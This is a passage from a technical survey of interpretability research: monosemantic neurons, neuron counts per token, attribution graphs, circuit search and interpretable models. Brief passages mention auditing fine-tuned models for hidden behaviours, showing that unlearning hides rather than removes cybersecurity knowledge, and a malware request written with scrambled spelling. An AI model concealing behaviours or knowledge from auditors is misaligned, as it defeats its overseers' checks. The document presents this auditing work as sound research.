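and adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream. The vectors *g*, *u* and *w* are the neuron's weights, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The first factor acts as a gate, since the neuron does little when it is close to zero. The second factor can be positive or negative, so the neuron can either add *w* or subtract it. Cammarata treats these two directions as separate "poles", each of which may have its own job.

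In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one thing, although many also respond to a few closely related cases. About 7% do two related things, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what it calls recursive generalisation. As training continues, a neuron starts responding to cases related to those it already detects, and then to cases related to the new ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might consider its triggers unrelated. Under recursive generalisation, each trigger offers a clue to the next, whereas under superposition, knowing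 one would reveal almost nothing about the others.

The 1.7% figure from 2023 and the figure of about 90% from 2026 are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and tools and measured different things. The OpenAI project measured how good its descriptions were, while Cammarata counts how many jobs each pole has. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

### Removing the weak activations

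*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, reported more systematic tests in November on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons of the chosen experts in each layer and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations but raised the loss by only 2.9%.

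Weak activations are often the hardest to describe, but the model can mostly work without them. According to Tigges and colleagues, a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Short descriptions match the strongest activations best.

How much a 2.9% rise in loss matters depends on what the model has to do. For a model with a loss of 2, measured in natural logarithms, it means the correct next token gets about 6% less probability on a typical prediction. But the same average rise could occur if the correct token became about 330 times less likely for 1% of tokens and nothing changed for the rest. Bushnaq warned in 2024 that a small increase in loss can hide the removal of many features, and this applies to removing neurons as well as to inserting sparse autoencoders.

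Other models also show sparse activity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons were as sparse as sparse autoencoder features, and used the neurons to trace circuits. Researchers may therefore be able to work with a network's own neurons without having to consider more units than they would with autoencoder features.

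### Testing neuron descriptions

Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier parts of the network activate a neuron and which later parts use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes", each a role the neuron plays in some contexts. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Others had a few. One neuron mainly concerned Colorado but had a rare mode for "tornado". Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

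AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read a neuron's description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token. The researchers put these predictions in place of the real activations and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron they repaired.
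- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write new text. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Detection against random text is a fairly easy test. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge classifies 95% of passages of either kind correctly. In 1,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about 50. Fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would strongly activate the neuron, although this is still about 19 times the rate for all passages.

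Simulation is more demanding because it requires the description to predict how strongly the neuron fires, and because it measures the effect on the model. In essence, the score is

(loss with the neuron ablated − loss with simulated activations) ÷ (the largest reduction in loss that a simulation could achieve)

For strong activations, the average score was 73% of the loss that the best possible simulation could recover, which can be less than the total increase in loss from ablating the neuron. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could recover 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.0058, or 58% of the increase.

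The simulation test also gives some protection against the problem of random networks. Removing a neuron from a random network does not make its predictions worse, so there would be no real damage to repair. A detection test gives less protection, because a neuron in a random network could respond reliably to particular words.

### What neurons add to the output

A description of when a neuron fires doesn't explain what the neuron does. A neuron that detects Colorado might strengthen the "Colorado" signal in the residual stream or remove it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. Neurons that strengthen what they detect were the most common type in the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards neurons that weaken it.

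*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what individual neurons contribute to a network. A neuron always adds or subtracts the same vector *w*, so researchers can translate that vector into words, which Shone and Dunlap did with a tool called the J-lens. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

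One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from these inputs, but its output has a single function, which is to add "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

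Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, as one might expect in an architecture where every layer adds to the same stream. An interface to a deep network therefore doesn't need to give researchers a new vocabulary for every layer.

Facts were distributed across neurons but still readable. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An interface that named only one of them would therefore mislead users about how the model stores the fact, even if it labeled that neuron correctly.

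### The dispute over "readable"

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's claim stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, because researchers so far understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the leading models.

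Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles that have one main function. Understanding a model's inner workings also requires knowing how its parts combine, and Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is still an open question.

The figure of 90% also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that it changes with the threshold for ignoring weak activations. In small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% of the neurons Cammarata examined had no arbitrary mixture of jobs. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, which can count as part of the same job or as separate ones. The same neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that in many of those cases the next word was "boat".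 The tool had assessed the neuron using only the preceding text.

Flexible definitions are risky because a researcher who looks hard enough can find something in common between almost any two triggers. The best safeguard is to write the description first and then test it on new text, as Tigges and colleagues did. Their results support the claim that a neuron's strong activations usually have a small number of roles that a short text can describe, which is more modest than the claim in the essay's title.

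Other studies have been less favourable to neurons:

- *NeuronScope* (2026) still treats many neurons in language models as polysemantic. It separates each neuron's activations into distinct meanings and describes them individually. In three open models, this predicted activations better than writing a single description in one pass.
- *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret.
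- *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* looked for units that both describe a model's activity accurately and stay clear when the text changes. Neither neurons nor commonly used learned features fully met both requirements.

*NeuronScope* disagrees with Tigges and colleagues less than its terminology suggests, since both divide a neuron's activity into a few parts and label each one. The AlexNet result is harder to reconcile with the claim that neurons are the natural units of neural networks in general. But AlexNet is older than InceptionV1 and lacks the architectural improvements that Cammarata credits with making neurons clearer.

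Descriptions may also fail on unusual text. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of test texts is crucial because a main purpose of interpretability is to predict behaviour in new situations. They suggest testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, system prompts, malicious prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. They also propose judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than the prompt alone does.

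### How many neurons it takes to predict one token

Even perfect labels would be of limited use if a reader needed hundreds of thousands of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons language models need for each token, using 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study limited the rise in loss to 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues, and found the smallest share of neurons that kept each model within that limit.

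In all four families of dense models (models without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs is much higher. The same happened in the other families:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
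|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons needed per token grows more slowly than the model. Gemma 3's largest model has 100 times as many parameters as its smallest but needs only about 20 times as many neurons per token. For a reader, though, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the network. A short answer such as "Austin" might be a single token. At five seconds a description, reading about the 14,000 neurons that the smallest model needs for one token would take about 19 hours. Reading about the 286,000 that the largest model needs would take about 397 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work.

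The study gives limited evidence about depth, because larger dense models usually have both more layers and wider ones. A comparison of two mixture-of-experts models from the Granite family is more informative. The larger one needed more neurons per token, mostly because it had more layers.

These counts depend on the 2.9% limit. They also measure how many neurons the model needs to predict text well in general, and a person who wants to know why it wrote "Austin" instead of "Houston" might need to see far fewer. Software could rank or group the neurons so that nobody had to read every label. The reading times are an argument against listing all the active neurons, but they do not rule out interfaces that use neuron labels in other ways.

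inneratom-ai also raised two questions about the Goodfire results. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, every token passes through a shared expert as well as the ones that the router chooses, and their experiment left this shared expert untouched. Once its neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

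It is also unclear how much of the experts' apparent clarity comes from the router. If a router sends an expert mostly punctuation, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in punctuation whatever they compute. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. This objection may not apply to the model from the Goodfire paper, whose choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Since an expert's neurons receive only the tokens the router sends them, a description that holds for those tokens is accurate for the model as it normally runs. The objection is more serious when extending the results to dense models, which have no router.

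None of this tests whether 90% of neuron poles have one main function, because a model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if every one of them had a clear label.

### What labelled neurons can and cannot explain

Labels are most useful when a question involves only a few neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then tried using them for safety work. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Unlike sparse autoencoders or probes, these neurons required no additional training.

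Examining neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. In another test, Shone and Dunlap studied methods for making a model forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge, and examining neurons helped show that most of these methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Behavioural tests can miss this difference because a model may give the same answers in either case.

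Using labels to show that a model does not do something is much harder. Gemma 3's largest model needs 286,000 neurons for a token. If 3% of them had no good description, which is in the middle of Cammarata's range for Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 would remain unexplained. A rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on some of these. It could also depend on a combination of neurons that all have harmless labels, and 286,000 neurons form about 41 billion pairs.

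Neuron labels also leave out the attention layers, and they don't show the order in which the model used its intermediate results. Suppose an interface lists the labels "Texas", "state capitals" and "Austin" for the question about Dallas. The model might have identified Dallas as being in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have gone straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", with the "Texas" neurons active but irrelevant to the answer. The list would be the same in both cases, even if every label were correct.

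## Tracing a computation through many layers

An attribution graph can help show whether a model reached "Austin" by way of "Texas" or directly from "Dallas", because its arrows indicate which features influenced which others. In the best-known graphs, however, the arrows describe a second network that researchers trained to imitate parts of the original model. How far a reader can trust the arrows depends on how closely the second network imitates those parts.

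### Building a replacement model

Influence is hard to trace through an MLP layer. A sparse autoencoder feature typically combines a great many neurons, as *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* points out, and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. That paper instead used transcoders, which are wide networks that predict an MLP layer's output from its input with only a few active features. Transcoders imitate the layer's calculation rather than describing the activations it produces, as sparse autoencoders do.

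Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *x*_*k* is the stream at layer *k*, the transcoder computes

*a*_*k* = JumpReLU(*E*_*k* *x*_*k*)

*y′*_*k* = *D*_1,*k* *a*_1 + *D*_2,*k* *a*_2 + … + *D*_*k*,*k* *a*_*k*

where *a*_*k* lists how active the layer's features are, and *y′*_*k* imitates the real MLP output *y*_*k*. JumpReLU turns every value below a threshold into zero. Training sets the weights *E* and *D* to make the squared differences between *y′*_*k* and *y*_*k* small, with a penalty for using many features at once.

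The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention layers.

### From one prompt to a graph

To draw a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers follow these steps:

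1. They run the prompt through the original model and record its attention weights, rescaling factors and MLP outputs.
2. They calculate which transcoder features are active at each token.
3. They add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the imitation.
4. They hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their recorded values and calculate how much each feature influences each later one.
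5. They prune the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
6. They group features with similar roles by hand and draw the groups as boxes.

Step 4 is simple because nothing nonlinear remains between one feature and the next. The influence of feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

(activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

and the influences on *t* add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 1.5. If a "capital" feature contributes 0.8 and an error term 0.2, the total is 2.5, and "Texas" supplies 60% of it.

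Pruning also has to take account of indirect influence. If "say Austin" in turn supplies half the input to the output "Austin", the route through it gives "Texas" 30% of the influence on the answer. With the shares in a table *A*, the influence along routes of every length is

*A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …

The error terms make the corrected replacement model's output match the original's exactly on this prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two networks work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a straight-line approximation of a curve, which is exact at one point and can be badly wrong further away.

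### The graph for Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". Arrows also run straight from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use an intermediate step and a shortcut at the same time.

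The researchers finalized their labels and groups before testing them on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the answer was no longer a capital. Together with the swap of Texas for California described earlier, these results are good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer.

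Some of the agreement is automatic, though. The intervention holds MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual answer as the most important evidence. To change an answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values. If setting a feature to zero isn't enough, the graph probably omits other parts of the model that serve some of the same function.

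Graphs can also reveal methods that few people would guess. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one route that computed the last digit and others that estimated the size of the total. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, but the same pattern would have given 92, since 6 plus 6 is 12.

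### How much of the model a graph captures

The most direct test is to run the replacement model without error terms. Ameisen and colleagues did this on tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. The replacement model's top prediction matched the 18-layer model's about 50% of the time, and its MLP outputs had a normalised error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for the Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder.

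Error terms have arrows leading out of them but none leading in, so a trace that reaches one has to stop. In the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", known sources supplied 80% of the input to the nodes that mattered most. But when the researchers traced influence all the way back, only 61% of it started at the words of the prompt and the rest at error terms. Other graphs can be much worse. In one example, the model refused to write malware when the request used scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had set off the refusal.

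With the usual settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of about 500, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. In one graph of how a model completes an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

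The diagrams in the papers are even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much these diagrams explain, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one indicating that the prompt is about mathematics. That choice is reasonable for an illustration, but it means nobody knows how complete the published diagrams are.

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. When the method worked, a trained reader could usually get the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, reports that several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, which are much smaller than the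 leading models.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even when their inactivity matters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a graph would have to show what suppressed these features.

### Explaining attention

Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. For example, one prompt mentions an "Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence after a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds "Sally". In the original graph, an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer shows that the model copied the name, but not how it selected which word to copy.

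Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled in part of this gap. An attention head calculates a score for each pair of tokens by multiplying together the stream at one token, a table of weights and the stream at the other. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features. In the Sally example, some of the largest terms linked features at the second "Aunt" with "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the score calculation in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

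This creates a lot more to read. If 100 features are active at each token, a single head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features. The terms also don't fully explain the attention weight, which depends on how the score compares with the scores for the other tokens.

Depth adds a further problem, because information can pass through a chain of attention heads. If each layer has 32 heads and information can also bypass the layer through the residual stream, there are 33^5, or about 39 million, routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid tracing these routes by describing the stream with a new sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. However, they lose the simple linear arrows through the MLPs, and their graphs still contain error terms. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War,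 they found that attention heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but error terms obscured much of how the model had determined which answer was correct.

### How errors add up

Errors in explaining each layer of a very deep network don't have to compound, but it is natural to worry that they will. If an explanation kept 99% of what matters at each of 100 layers and the losses multiplied, about 37% (0.99^100) would remain. At 95% per layer, less than 1% would remain.

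If 100 layers each add the same vector to the residual stream with an error of 1%, and no layer reacts to earlier errors, the total is off by at most 1%, and by less if some errors cancel out. Later layers can also compensate for a disturbance. But errors can grow much faster than in the simple calculation, as in the tent network, where every layer doubles them.

Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes inside the original 18-layer model and its corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Over more layers, their directions gradually drifted apart, and their sizes could diverge drastically. The researchers suspect that the fixed rescaling factors cause much of the difference in size. They conclude that the graphs predict effects reasonably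 well a few layers away, but much worse many layers away.

Across 20 prompts, the graphs ranked influences fairly well. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. An interface might therefore identify the important arrows even when it can't predict exactly what changing them would do.

In an attribution graph, the number of steps in a route can matter more than the number of layers in the network. If known sources supply 80% of the input at every step, a two-step route keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step route keeps 41%. Cross-layer features shorten the routes. For an analogy that involved matching Copenhagen to its country, the average route had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders, which each imitate a single layer.

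A shorter path in the graph may not match the model's actual computation. With ordinary transcoders, the Copenhagen graph included a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. This is much easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the signal step by step, with "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, the simpler graph omits this process.

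### The same output by a different method

A replacement can also imitate a layer perfectly on familiar inputs and still use a different method. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives an example with a layer that calculates the absolute value of each number in a list, which two ReLU units can do exactly:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random, mostly empty lists learned these same units. Olah then changed the training data so that 5% of it was a single list, with a 1 in each of its first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once. Training penalises active features, so it favours using one instead of three. A graph based on this transcoder would suggest that the layer had memorised the list, although the layer treats it like any other.

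Matching the original at every layer does limit such differences. Olah gives the analogy of two sorting programs, which are probably the same program if they have to hold the same contents in memory after every step. In the toy example, training the transcoder to match the layer's slopes as well as its outputs removed the false feature. Olah describes these results as very preliminary, and they don't show how often the problem occurs in language models.

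### Circuits made of neurons

Given the problems with replacement models, an obvious alternative is to trace the original network's neurons. Researchers had mostly avoided this because they expected the circuits to be too large. Arora and colleagues, some of them at the AI lab Transluce, found that much of the difference in circuit size came from how earlier studies had measured neurons.

Those comparisons used the output of the whole MLP layer, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using the activations of individual neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also changed how they scored each neuron's importance. Their method holds the attention weights, rescaling factors and part of each neuron's nonlinearity fixed, much as an attribution graph does, and needs only one backward pass.

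The researchers tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They replaced the activations of all the MLP neurons outside a circuit with their averages. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of it.

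This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that language models need between 14,000 and 286,000 neurons per token, because the two studies measured different things. The 200 neurons explain only the choice between two forms of a verb, since the averages already carry the information that a verb comes next. That choice is a much narrower question than how the model predicts text.

Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 formed the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron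 could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

Researchers can therefore find a small, faithful circuit for a narrow task without a trained replacement. Using neurons requires no error terms and no extra training, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 9 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues did find that transcoder features outperformed neurons, but they selected neurons by how active the neurons were. Arora and colleagues object that a fair comparison would apply the same tracing method to both.

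Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A circuit also includes the connections between neurons, and keeping over 80% of the preference for the right verb took about 100,000 of them. Grouping the neurons, by hand or with software, again raises the question of how much the groups leave out.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

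Finding the smallest faithful circuit is difficult because a network with *n* parts has 2^*n* possible circuits, which is too many to try for a large network. Checking even one circuit on every input can also be very hard. Suppose a small network tests whether a combination of yes-or-no facts satisfies a logical formula. A circuit with no parts, which always answers "no", matches the network only if no combination satisfies the formula. Deciding whether any combination does is the Boolean satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2025 that many versions of the search for circuits are intractable in the worst case.

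The search becomes easier if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare several standards:

- A circuit is quasi-minimal if it contains at least one part whose removal would make it unfaithful.
- It is locally minimal if this is true of every part in it.
- It is subset-minimal if removing any group of its parts would make it unfaithful.
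- It is cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit has fewer parts.

Finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes very few tests. One way is to put the parts in order and use binary search to find a point where the first *k* parts are enough but the first *k* − 1 are not. For a network with 350,208 neurons, this takes about 19 tests. The method that Hadad and colleagues use for locally minimal circuits can need a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of parts, which here is about 120 billion. But a quasi-minimal circuit might contain almost the whole network, so it may not help a reader much.

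Practical methods avoid the worst case by giving up guarantees. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) requires computation proportional to *L*(*L* − 1), where *L* is the number of places in the model that it considers. Doubling *L* roughly quadruples the computation, which is manageable. Like the tracing methods described above, this method may miss a smaller or more accurate circuit.

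Some guarantees are possible for trained networks. Hadad and colleagues used software that calculates strict limits on a network's outputs to find circuits in image classifiers that satisfy

|circuit(*z*) − network(*z*)| ≤ δ

for every input *z* within a set distance of a chosen image. Circuits found by testing a sample of inputs could fail this standard after extremely small changes to the image. The experiments show that trained networks can be easier to analyse than the worst case, although these classifiers are far smaller than large language models.

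Worst-case hardness doesn't mean that the networks people train are hard cases, or that they get harder with each layer. Readers also rarely need the smallest possible circuit. But finding a plausible circuit with a fast method doesn't show that it is the only one.

### When several circuits fit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate this last problem with a network that has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Its six parts compute

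- *v*₁ = *x*₂
- *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁
- *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ XOR *x*₂
- *v*₆ = *x*₂ XOR *x*₂

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network combines all six parts with XOR. Most of them cancel out, and the output is always equal to *x*₂.

The part *v*₁ gives the right output by itself, and so do *v*₂ and *v*₄ together. These two circuits have no parts in common. The first suggests that the network reads *x*₂ directly, and the second that it mixes the two inputs and then removes *x*₁. Of the 64 possible sets of parts, 16 match the network on every input. Ablation also can't distinguish *v*₁ from the pair, because removing *v*₁ or removing the pair makes the rest of the network always return 0.

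Choosing the smallest circuit would favour *v*₁, but all six parts are running, and the shortest explanation is not necessarily the true one. Language models can have similar redundancy, such as the two routes from "Dallas" to "Austin" or the backup parts in GPT-2. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that perhaps the greatest challenge in finding circuits is that several circuit descriptions can exist for one behaviour, and that the result can depend on how researchers do the analysis.

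Coarse descriptions may be more stable than lists of parts. The graphs of the Dallas question came from different models and used different units, but they produced the same six groups. The two results aren't fully independent, though, because Arora and colleagues knew the earlier groups and chose their 23 neurons by hand.

A stricter test can also rule out some circuits. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* recommends searching for the most damaging combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts to ablate. The search needs limits, or it can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise. In the toy network, both short explanations fail this test. If *v*₁ alone explained the output, removing only *v*₂ would make no difference, but removing it changes the output whenever *x*₁ is 1. The smallest circuit that passes contains *v*₁,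 *v*₂, *v*₃, *v*₄ and *v*₅, which is nearly the entire network.

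## Simplifying the network itself

If a complex network has no short and faithful explanation, a developer can build a simpler model that has one. The simpler model can replace the complex one, or it can act as a stand-in that people study while the complex model stays in use. Replacing the complex model removes the faithfulness problem, because the explanation is the model itself. The theorems on explanation length still apply, but they limit what the model can compute. With a stand-in, any difference between the two models is a possible error in the explanation.

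### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for deploying the simpler model in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that matched the original model exactly would make the original unnecessary. This is true of stand-ins, though a partial explanation can still be accurate. A stand-in that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a defendant cannot know whether their case is among them.

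Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative with three rules:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
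- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

In all other cases it predicts no arrest. The two models were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules are also easier to apply correctly. If clerks have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers wrongly, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

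CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is very hard in the worst case, but it took less than a minute for the Florida data.

COMPAS is a weak test of whether simple models can replace deep networks, because experts designed it without machine learning. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could interpret the model if the company published it. The comparison shows that three public rules can match COMPAS's score, which is complicated and secret.

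Rudin also expects companies to resist interpretable models, since few customers would pay for each prediction from a model with only three rules. One proposal is to ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

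### How much accuracy simple models lose

Rudin rejects the usual objection that simpler models are less accurate when the data has meaningful features, such as age or number of prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped the team correct the data, which improved performance much more.

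Later evidence on tabular data mostly supports Rudin. One popular kind of interpretable model, the generalised additive model, computes

*f*(*x*) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*_*d*(*x*_*d*)

Each feature has its own curve, so a page of graphs can show the entire model. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) reports that a modern version of this model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, is competitive with random forests and XGBoost, which combine many decision trees. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a transformer with a readable effect for each feature performed about as well as its black-box counterpart. On tabular data, boosted decision trees generally outperform deep networks anyway, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

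Additive models do have a clear limit, because they cannot represent features that matter only in combination. For two yes-or-no inputs, any additive model satisfies

*f*(0, 0) + *f*(1, 1) = *f*(0, 1) + *f*(1, 0)

For XOR, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so no choice of curves can fit it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* describes a corresponding loss of performance on datasets where complex interactions dominate.

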